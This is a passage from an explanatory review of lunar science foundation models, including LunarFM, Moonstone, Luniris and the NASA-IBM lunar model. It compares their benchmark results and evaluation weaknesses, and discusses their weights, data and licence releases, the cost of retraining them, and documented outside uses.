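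The order of release is different. Trillium planned to publish LunarFM in May 2026. A workshop version of the paper (Girona-Mata, Goski and colleagues, *LunarFM*) still promised a release "in the near future". The full paper, published in July (Girona-Mata, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026, *LunarFM*), gives a website for all code and data. In November, however, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026, *Luniris*) left LunarFM out of their comparison because they could not find public code or weights. They did use Moonstone's data and code, which Prasad and Mazumder (2026, *Moonstone*) had released in July. Moonstone is the earliest of the four models that another team is known to have obtained and used.

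IBM Research makes a narrower claim, that the NASA-IBM model is the first to combine many kinds of measurement at different viewing angles and spatial scales. This claim is sound, because LunarFM and Moonstone learned from finished maps on a single grid, without the positions of the Sun and camera. According to The Next Web, SomBench's creators describe the dataset as "the first unified, machine-learning-ready dataset of the Moon". That claim is weaker, because Moonstone's 28 aligned maps came out two months earlier. SomBench's new contributions were metre-scale images and repeated views of the same ground under different lighting.

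### One summary for each map square

LunarFM reduces each square of the Moon to a short list of numbers that scientists can analyse on an ordinary computer. Girona-Mata and colleagues divided the area between 70°S and 70°N into 201,600 squares, each half a degree on a side. The model's 18 data channels cover visible and ultraviolet brightness, elevation, temperature, rock abundance, radar and gravity.

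1. The software resizes every channel to 112 by 112 pixels, or about 135 metres per pixel from north to south.
2. It cuts each group of channels into patches of 8 by 8 pixels and hides 85% of them.
3. The network learns to reconstruct all the channels. An extra token, which belongs to no particular patch, gathers information from the whole square.
4. After training, the network processes each complete square and keeps only the extra token, a vector of 768 numbers.

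A square starts as 18 × 112 × 112 = 225,792 numbers, so its summary is 294 times smaller. That matches the 300-fold compression in the press release. Squares with similar summaries tend to have similar ground, so a scientist can pick a landing site and search for others like it.

The most practical test used ten labelled squares. Five came from regions that geologists had identified as rich in titanium, and five had very little. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, learned from their summaries to estimate titanium everywhere else. Over 20 trials, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.784 with the reference map, with a standard deviation of 0.025. With ten randomly chosen squares, the correlation was 0.653 and the standard deviation 0.267. Choosing good examples clearly helped. (The press release instead mentions eight samples from the Apollo landings,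 a test that the paper does not report.)

The test has no baseline, so it does not show how much the pretraining helped. A random forest given the average of each original channel might also do well, because titanium affects the ratio of ultraviolet to visible light and the inputs include seven WAC bands. Girona-Mata and colleagues leave this comparison to future work.

The team also tested whether the summaries could identify which of 49 geological units dominates a square. The classifier was right 33.6% of the time when the training and test areas formed alternating diagonal bands. Accuracy fell to 19.8% when the easternmost fifth of the map was reserved for testing, and to 14.6% for the northernmost fifth. Some units occur mainly in one region, so a classifier trained elsewhere has few examples of them. LunarFM looks better suited to filling in a partly labelled map than to exploring a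 region with no labels.

### Combining maps with different coverage

Moonstone covers the whole Moon, including places that some instruments missed. Its radar maps cover only 16–18% of the surface, while its elevation and gravity data cover all of it. Prasad and Mazumder sorted the 28 channels into seven groups, such as surface, thermal and radar. Where a group has no data, the software inserts a placeholder and stops the other tokens from using information from it. Without this rule, accuracy on the 49 geological units fell from 52.4% to 47.8%, a larger drop than removing any other design feature caused.

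Combining instruments improved results on the same test. A model pretrained and tested on the surface maps alone reached 41.5%, and no other single group did better. These figures are for a frozen encoder, and fine-tuning raised the full model to 56.3%. With only five labelled examples per unit, the frozen model scored 23.7%, compared with 14.4% for a model trained from scratch.

Prasad and Mazumder also adapted three Earth models to the lunar maps. Prithvi-EO-2.0 was the best of them on geology, at 42.0%, barely above the 40.1% for training from scratch. They conclude that pretraining on the Moon is essential, but some of their evidence is weaker than it looks:

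- The main text describes the scratch baseline as a randomly initialised encoder, while the supplement describes a much smaller convolutional network. If the supplement is right, the comparison mixes the effects of pretraining and design.
- The composition test asks for iron and titanium, whose maps are among the model's 28 input channels. Its R² of 0.924 says little about whether the model could estimate them from other measurements.
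- The main results use a random split of neighbouring patches, and pretraining covered the entire map, including the test areas. Testing at 70° to 80° latitude lowered the geology score to 51.2%, but the encoder had already trained on unlabelled maps of those latitudes.

Luniris builds on Moonstone. Ren and colleagues kept 26 of Moonstone's channels and replaced its two radar channels with four from a new mosaic of 6,832 radar images, which covers about 62% of the lunar surface. They also drew each training crop on a local grid with the same spacing in metres at every latitude, so craters near the poles aren't stretched as they are on Moonstone's latitude-longitude grid.

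Luniris also adjusts for patches that are only partly covered. If radar data exist for 64 of the 256 pixels in a patch, the software records a coverage of 64/256 = 0.25 and sets the missing pixels to zero. The input layer then adds up only about a quarter of the usual signal, which could look like a weak radar echo. Luniris therefore divides the result by 0.25 to restore its strength, and adds the coverage to the token as information for the encoder.

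An extra training term accounts for differences in resolution. If the camera image of a patch is hidden and only gravity is visible there, the gravity data cannot show where the small craters are. Luniris treats gravity as having a resolution of 5 km, or about 21 pixels, which is wider than the 16-pixel patch. The extra term therefore compares little more than the average brightness of the predicted and true patches. The usual pixel-by-pixel comparison still applies, with four times the weight of the extra term.

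The benefit of these additions varies by task. The full model scored a mean IoU of 0.693 on outlining craters, compared with 0.678 for a version that had the correction for missing pixels but lacked the coverage information and the resolution term. The full model did worse at predicting thermal measurements from the other maps, with an R² of 0.923 compared with 0.947 for the partial version.

### Why the geology scores cannot be ranked

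Three of the four teams have published a score for their own model on the same map of 49 geological units. Moonstone scored 56.3%, Luniris 37.9% and LunarFM 33.6%. These scores do not establish that Moonstone is far ahead.

LunarFM classifies squares about 15 km across, while the other two classify patches about 60 km across at the equator. How each team divided the Moon into training and test areas matters even more. Ren and colleagues split it into 768 equal-area regions and kept the training and test regions apart in both pretraining and fine-tuning. When they retrained Moonstone under these conditions, it scored 35.6% after fine-tuning.

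Some of that drop could come from the retraining, since Ren and colleagues had to add features that the Moonstone paper describes but its public code lacks. But Prithvi-EO-2.0 also fell, from 42.0% to 28.1%, which suggests the new test is harder. Moonstone's lead over Prithvi in outlining craters shrank from 13 points to 2. Pretraining on lunar data still helps in these results, but much less than Prasad and Mazumder reported.

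### The NASA-IBM model against Luniris

Ren and colleagues provide the only direct comparison with the NASA-IBM model. They tested it alongside Luniris, Moonstone and six Earth models on ten tasks, six from Moonstone's benchmark and four from SomBench. All the models used the same data splits, and the team chose the training settings using validation data.

This table gives the results on Moonstone's tasks after full fine-tuning. The plain autoencoder was trained on the same maps as Luniris but lacks its special features.

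| Task | Measure | NASA-IBM | Moonstone | Plain autoencoder | Luniris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geological unit | Accuracy | 34.2% | 35.6% | 36.2% | 37.3% |
| Surface age | Accuracy | 48.4% | 50.5% | 51.7% | 53.2% |
| Iron and titanium | R² | 0.910 | 0.884 | 0.922 | 0.911 |
| Thermal measurements | R² | 0.877 | 0.931 | 0.940 | 0.941 |
| Lava plains | Mean IoU | 0.923 | 0.932 | 0.919 | 0.925 |
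| Large craters | Mean IoU | 0.666 | 0.631 | 0.656 | 0.693 |

Luniris beats the NASA-IBM model on all six tasks, whether or not the encoders are frozen. But Luniris had a considerable advantage because it was pretrained on these 30 channels at this resolution. The NASA-IBM model had pretrained inputs for only seven of them, so Ren and colleagues added new ones for the other 23. With frozen encoders, even the plain autoencoder beat the NASA-IBM model on every task. The closer match between pretraining and test data therefore probably explains much of Luniris's lead.

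SomBench reverses the advantage.

| Task | Measure | NASA-IBM, LoRA | Luniris, LoRA | NASA-IBM, full | Luniris, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craters at 100 m | mAP | 0.257 | 0.241 | 0.255 | 0.237 |
| Craters at 1 m | mAP | 0.168 | 0.166 | 0.164 | 0.165 |
| Irregular mare patches | Mean IoU | 0.762 | 0.694 | 0.749 | 0.638 |
| Ice prospectivity | RMSE (lower is better) | 0.033 | 0.031 | 0.028 | 0.028 |

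The NASA-IBM model is clearly better on the 100-metre craters, where it leads by 0.016 with LoRA. Its scores in the developers' own five runs had a standard deviation of only 0.002. It also leads on the mare patches, though that test has only ten tiles. The differences on 1-metre craters are too small to be meaningful. On ice, Luniris is 5% better with LoRA. Both models do better with full fine-tuning, and the NASA-IBM model is then very slightly ahead.

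The main results table in the Luniris paper shows only one fine-tuning method per task. It gives full fine-tuning for the 1-metre craters and LoRA for ice, the two cases where Luniris leads. Showing LoRA for the craters and full fine-tuning for ice instead would put the NASA-IBM model first on all four tasks. The supplement has the complete results, but the main paper alone gives a more favourable picture of Luniris. Ren and colleagues also report only one score per setting, with no measure of variation between runs.

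They do not seem to have put the NASA-IBM model at a disadvantage. Its scores closely match those its developers reported on the 100-metre craters and on ice, and are higher on the 1-metre craters. This is a useful outside check on the published results. The 1-metre test set had 63 tiles, as in the SomBench paper, not 62 as in the model paper, so the public data probably follow the SomBench version.

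None of the Earth models scored above 0.175 on the 100-metre craters, whereas Fraccaro and colleagues got 0.208 from a ResNet-50 with random weights. Something in the set-up may have lowered the Earth models' scores, so Luniris's large lead over them on this task is weak evidence that lunar pretraining helps.

### Choosing a model for the job

LunarFM is the simplest starting point for regional composition, if its summaries can be downloaded. A scientist with a few labelled areas could use them to make a first map without training a neural network. Moonstone is the easier choice for fine-tuning a model on maps of minerals, heat and gravity together. Luniris did better than Moonstone on most of these tasks, but its weights are not public, so a user would have to train it first.

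The NASA-IBM model is the natural choice for metre-scale landforms because it is the only one of the four pretrained on NAC images. The case for it is stronger for irregular mare patches than for craters, because Luniris, pretrained on maps with 237-metre pixels, detected 1-metre craters just as well after fine-tuning. SwinV2-B, pretrained on photographs, also matched the NASA-IBM model in the developers' own test, so it is worth trying on small craters too.

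LunarFM is unsuitable for polar work because it stops at 70° latitude. Prasad and Mazumder warn that most of Moonstone's maps have limited coverage beyond that latitude. The NASA-IBM model is the best available option because it can take the polar layers as input and its weights are public. Luniris nearly equals it on ice prospectivity, which is a calculated score, not a measurement of ice.

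## Releasing the weights, data and code, and who has used them

NASA and IBM have put the weights of all their Earth, solar and lunar models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. NASA called the first Prithvi model open source in 2023, and IBM used the same term for the lunar model. The term has a settled meaning for ordinary software: anyone may read, change and redistribute the source code. A trained model's weights are produced by running code on data, and its developers can publish the weights, code or data without the others.

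### What an open release contains

| Part | What it lets other people do |
|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model and fine-tune it |
| Pretraining data | Look for errors and for overlaps with the test data, or train a different model |
| Pretraining code | Repeat the pretraining, or change one feature and compare |
| Fine-tuning code | Repeat the published adaptations and start new ones |
| Test sets | Compare other models on the same tasks |
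| Documentation | Prepare inputs correctly and know the model's limits |
| Licence | Know whether they may copy, change or sell the material |

Live Science's *Powerful new AI model will map the moon's surface in more detail* explains that researchers could fine-tune the lunar model for specific questions because it is open source. Fine-tuning requires only the weights, some code and a licence that permits it. Checking the developers' results can also require the pretraining data and code. Scientists would need the data to find out whether a crater detector's test craters were used in pretraining, and the code to retrain the model without lighting information and see how much that information helped.

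The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit organisation that approves open-source software licences, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. Under this definition, a developer has to release:

- the weights
- the complete code for preparing the data, training the model and running it
- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

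The Open Source Initiative (OSI) requires terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. It accepts a description of the training data in place of the data themselves, because the law prevents developers from sharing some kinds, such as medical records. Critics consider this too lenient, since nobody can retrain a model on a description. Their objection is weaker for NASA's models, because the archives used to train them are public.

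### What NASA and IBM have released

| | Prithvi-EO | Prithvi WxC | Surya | Lunar model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public | Public | Public | Public |
| Pretraining data | Public archive (HLS) | Public archive (MERRA-2) | Corrected solar images | The prepared tiles (SomBench) |
| Help with fine-tuning | Code and fine-tuned versions | Code and fine-tuned versions | Fine-tuned flare models | Code for the four published tests |
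| Test data | Public sets such as GEO-Bench | MERRA-2 from 2020 onwards | SuryaBench | SomBench's four tasks |

The Surya and lunar model releases are more complete than the earlier Prithvi-EO release in that they include data the teams had already corrected and aligned. Prithvi-EO's training images came from a public archive, but repeating its pretraining means selecting millions of image sequences from that archive again.

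The releases are weakest on pretraining code. The *hls-foundation-os* entry in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, describes the public repository for the first Prithvi model as a collection of fine-tuning examples, which show how to adapt the model but not how IBM trained it. For the lunar model, Fraccaro and colleagues list the pretrained weights, fine-tuning code and test sets among their releases, but for pretraining they mention only a configuration file.

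A configuration file contains settings such as the learning rate and the number of training steps, but not the program that loads the tiles, draws the input and target tokens, and combines the NAC and WAC batches. The file should fill some gaps in the paper, which does not give the number of tokens in each sample. But another team would have to write the missing program or adapt a similar one, and small differences could change the result. The Luniris team had this problem with Moonstone, whose public code lacked features that the paper described.

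Based on what Fraccaro and colleagues list, the lunar model's release includes more data than the OSI definition requires, but less code. They pretrained the model on exactly the data in the public dataset, so other researchers can inspect every tile. "Open weights and open data" would describe the model more accurately than "open source".

### Licences, names and hosts

NASA lists the lunar dataset on Amazon's registry of open data under the Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence (CC BY 4.0), which lets anyone copy, change and sell the material if they credit the source and indicate any changes. Users can download the files without an Amazon account.

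The registry lists the dataset as "NASA Lunar FM Bench, formerly known as SomBench". The paper and the Hugging Face pages still use the old name, so a search for either name may miss some of the material. Patil and colleagues direct users to Hugging Face for the four test sets, while the Amazon listing provides the large pretraining collection.

NASA describes the SomBench dataset as final. This makes results easier to compare, because everyone will use the same tiles, but it also leaves the dataset's gaps in place. While Patil and colleagues were writing their paper, the LRO camera team released aligned images of two more sites that it had photographed repeatedly, and SomBench includes neither. Adding them or correcting an error would now require a separate dataset or a change of plan.

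The terms for the lunar weights were less clear at the launch. The Next Web pointed out that IBM and NASA had not given a licence, a parameter count or a description of the architecture. The technical paper describes the architecture in detail but names no licence for the weights. The dataset's CC BY 4.0 licence does not automatically extend to a model trained on it. A company that wants to sell a service based on the model should therefore rely on the licence in the model's repository, not on the words "open source" in a press release. The fine-tuning toolkit, *TerraTorch*, has a separate Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification.

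The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia makes the processors on which IBM trained these models, and the purchase would also give it control of the main site from which people download them. The risk to users is modest as long as the licences allow others to keep and share copies. The lunar dataset's CC BY 4.0 licence cannot be withdrawn from people who follow its terms, so the dataset would remain usable even if a host removed it, provided someone had kept a copy. Few people will have done so, because the dataset is more than 40 terabytes.

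### NASA's policy and IBM's reasons

NASA's Science Mission Directorate, which funds the agency's science programmes, issued the current version of its policy on scientific information, SPD-41a, in 2022. Researchers it funds must make their peer-reviewed papers freely available without delay, and share the underlying data and software by the time of publication or the end of the award. The policy exempts material that NASA may not release, such as software subject to export controls.

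The policy fits the partnership's releases well, but it may not cover all of them. It applies to work that NASA funds, and under the 2023 agreement IBM pays for its own share. Pretraining code that IBM staff wrote at IBM's expense could therefore fall outside the policy. If so, NASA could bring such code under the policy in future agreements by requiring IBM to deliver it.

NASA also has a practical reason to publish the models. Rahul Ramachandran, who leads AI for science in the office of NASA's chief science data officer, cites the "tremendous amount of expense" of launching missions and collecting data. In NASA's account of the partnership, he says his office has to find ways to make full use of the resulting archive. Outside scientists can adapt a published model, so more people benefit from the data without NASA having to build each application.

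IBM contributes the modelling work and the software for adapting the models. It also sells products based on similar technology. IBM and NASA say IBM has developed fine-tuned versions of the Prithvi models for businesses under the name Granite. Publishing the base models gives competitors the same starting point, so IBM's income has to come from what it adds, such as specialised versions, support or computing.

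TerraTorch has a similar role. It works with models from many developers, and each scientist who learns it to use Prithvi becomes familiar with an IBM tool. In a case study for PyTorch, the software library TerraTorch is built on, IBM engineer Romeo Kienzler says the team can deploy fine-tuned models "from research to real-world client products". IBM is also applying the approach to electricity grids. Juan Bernabé-Moreno told NASA that the "building blocks" from the joint work could help IBM "massively" in building a foundation model for the grid.

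### What a university group could rerun

An ordinary research group could repeat the lunar model's fine-tuning tests. The largest test set has 1,000 crater tiles, each 512 by 512 pixels in five bands. At four bytes per value, it takes up about 5.2 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. The crater and ice tests process only four tiles at a time, so one modern graphics processor would probably be enough.

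Repeating all the published scores would be tedious, since the main comparisons required 285 training runs and the experiment that added one polar layer at a time required another 42. But a group could check the most important claims with far fewer. Testing the announced 19% gain on craters would take ten runs, five of the lunar model and five of SwinV2-B, each with half the tiles. With another 20 runs, the group could try four other learning rates for SwinV2-B and see whether better settings narrow the lead.

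The released files could also resolve some of the contradictions between the two lunar papers and show whether any of the 100-metre training and test tiles overlap.

Ren and colleagues repeated some of these tests for their comparison with Luniris, so the weights and test sets work for people who did not build them.

Pretraining the model again would be a much larger project, and the first obstacle is downloading the data. The 42.48 terabytes in Patil and colleagues' version would take almost four days over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The collection has about 43.2 million files, averaging one megabyte each, so a computer that fetched 100 files per second would need five days, however fast its connection.

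Several features of the dataset make this easier. Each layer is in its own folder, and the nine layers that the model receives as images account for only about 8.8 million files. The group would also need some of the other layers to calculate the tile averages, but it could leave out the geological map and the radar images. The catalogue records each tile's location, lighting and assignment to training, validation or testing, so users can choose a subset before downloading. The metre-scale track takes up only 1.6 terabytes, or 3% of the total, in the format that Fraccaro and colleagues used. A group could also avoid the download by renting processors in Amazon's Oregon data centres, where the files are stored.

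The lunar model's final training run took about 1,100 GPU-hours on H100s, or just under six days on a server with eight of them. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, repeating it would cost $3,300. Retraining the larger version of Prithvi-EO-2.0 would take ten months on a server with eight of the older A100s, so the lunar model is much more realistic to retrain.

Before the final run, the developers also trained nine tokenizers, the networks that turn image patches into codes, for 30 to 100 passes through the data each. If every pass covered all the training tiles, the tokenizers processed about 560 million tiles between them, compared with 230 million in the main run. The computation per tile differs because each tokenizer handles only one layer, but the total could easily exceed 1,100 hours. Fraccaro and colleagues do not say whether the release includes the trained tokenizers. Without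 them, another group would have to repeat this stage, and its tokenizers would produce different codes from the originals.

Anyone starting from the distributed files would probably also have to bundle them for fast reading. Patil and colleagues distribute each layer of each tile as a separate file, in a format common in Earth science. For training, Fraccaro and colleagues packed the data into large bundles so that the processors did not have to wait for millions of small files.

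Computing time may be available for free. Patil and colleagues thank the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Pilot, Nvidia and Voltage Park, a company that rents out AI processors, for supporting their work. A US university could apply for similar help. Once it had the processors and the tokenizers, the main task would be reconstructing the training program, which would take a skilled engineer weeks or months. NASA and IBM could remove most of that work by publishing their own program.

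### Downloads and other signs of interest

By May 2025, people had downloaded the two Prithvi-EO models 50,000 to 60,000 times, according to Ramachandran. He concludes that they are "being used quite extensively", although the NASA article that quotes him says it is hard to know who is using them and for what.

Downloads are a poor measure of use. A program may download the same model each time it runs on a fresh cloud computer, so one person can add hundreds to the count. A university can also download a model once and share it among many people. Some people who download a model never get it to run, or use it only briefly. The NASA article also says that "tens of thousands of users" have downloaded the Prithvi models, which treats each download as a different person.

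Activity on code repositories is a stronger sign, because it takes some effort. According to Ecosyste.ms, at the end of August 2025 the fine-tuning examples for the first Prithvi model had 363 stars, which users give to projects they like, and 94 forks, which are copies users make in their own accounts, often to modify the code. There were also 33 open issues, which include bug reports and requests for changes. These figures suggest a community of hundreds of interested developers, but they cover only one repository, and many scientists use models without leaving a public trace.

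### Documented users

The developers did not expect the best-known outside use of Prithvi. Early on, a group emailed NASA "out of the blue" to say that it had used the model to predict where locusts would breed in several regions of Africa. The group said it had long been trying to solve this problem but could not do so until the model came out. This is good evidence that an open release can reach people whom a planned programme would have missed. NASA does not name the group or give its results, so its account does not show how accurate the predictions were or whether anyone used them to control locusts.

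NASA's own researchers have fine-tuned Prithvi-EO-2.0 to map floods, wildfires, burn intensity, landslides and crops, Ramachandran told IBM Research. These are largely the same tasks the developers used to test the model, so this work is weaker evidence of wider demand than the locust project.

IBM is using Prithvi-EO in Kenya to support reforestation. The work includes estimating forest mass, tracking forest cover and identifying land that could store carbon, for use in the carbon-credit market. An overestimate would let someone sell credits for carbon that the trees had not stored. IBM has also detected urban heat islands, areas of a city that are hotter than their surroundings, in Baltimore and Johannesburg. Prithvi-EO's six bands measure reflected sunlight, not heat, so the temperatures must have come from additional data.

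Most other documented uses are research projects, several of which appear in the earlier sections on the Earth and Sun models. The table lists examples from across the series.

| Use | Who | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Locust breeding grounds | A group that NASA does not name | Predictions made, practical use unknown |
| Forests in Kenya | IBM | Applied project |
| Heat islands in two cities | IBM | Analysis |
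| Floods and clouds, processed in orbit | Researchers in South Australia | Demonstration on a satellite and the space station |
| Rain up to four days ahead | Colorado State University and colleagues | Test on past weather |
| Solar flares | Researchers in Germany, Spain and the United States | Test on past observations |
| Craters, mare patches and ice prospectivity | Ren and colleagues | Comparison of models |

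The lunar model has been public for less than three months, and a new scientific application usually takes longer than that to develop and publish. The comparison by Ren and colleagues is the clearest outside use so far. They added inputs for new kinds of data, which shows that others can extend the model. But Luniris is a separate model with its own weights, so it does not count as built on the lunar model. The developers themselves detected the new Falcon 9 crater, so that is not an outside use.

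### From experiment to routine operation

A model is in routine operation when it runs on new data on a regular schedule, someone is responsible for fixing it, and other people rely on the results. NOAA's AIGFS weather model meets that standard, but none of the uses in the table clearly does. The forest work in Kenya comes closest because it serves a practical purpose, but NASA's description omits how often the model runs and how IBM checks its estimates.

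An operator needs more than good test scores. A flood agency, for example, would have to know how often the model misses floods in its region, how quickly images arrive and what happens when a satellite fails. It would also need someone to retest the model after every software update. Open weights let the agency keep a fixed copy and run it on its own computers, even if IBM and NASA move on to a newer version, but it would still need staff to monitor the model.

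The research uses are still valuable, because scientists often need a map or an estimate only once, not on a schedule. The programme's stated aim is to help scientists use NASA's archives, so a better measure than downloads would be the number of published studies in which researchers checked a result from Prithvi, Surya or the lunar model against independent measurements.
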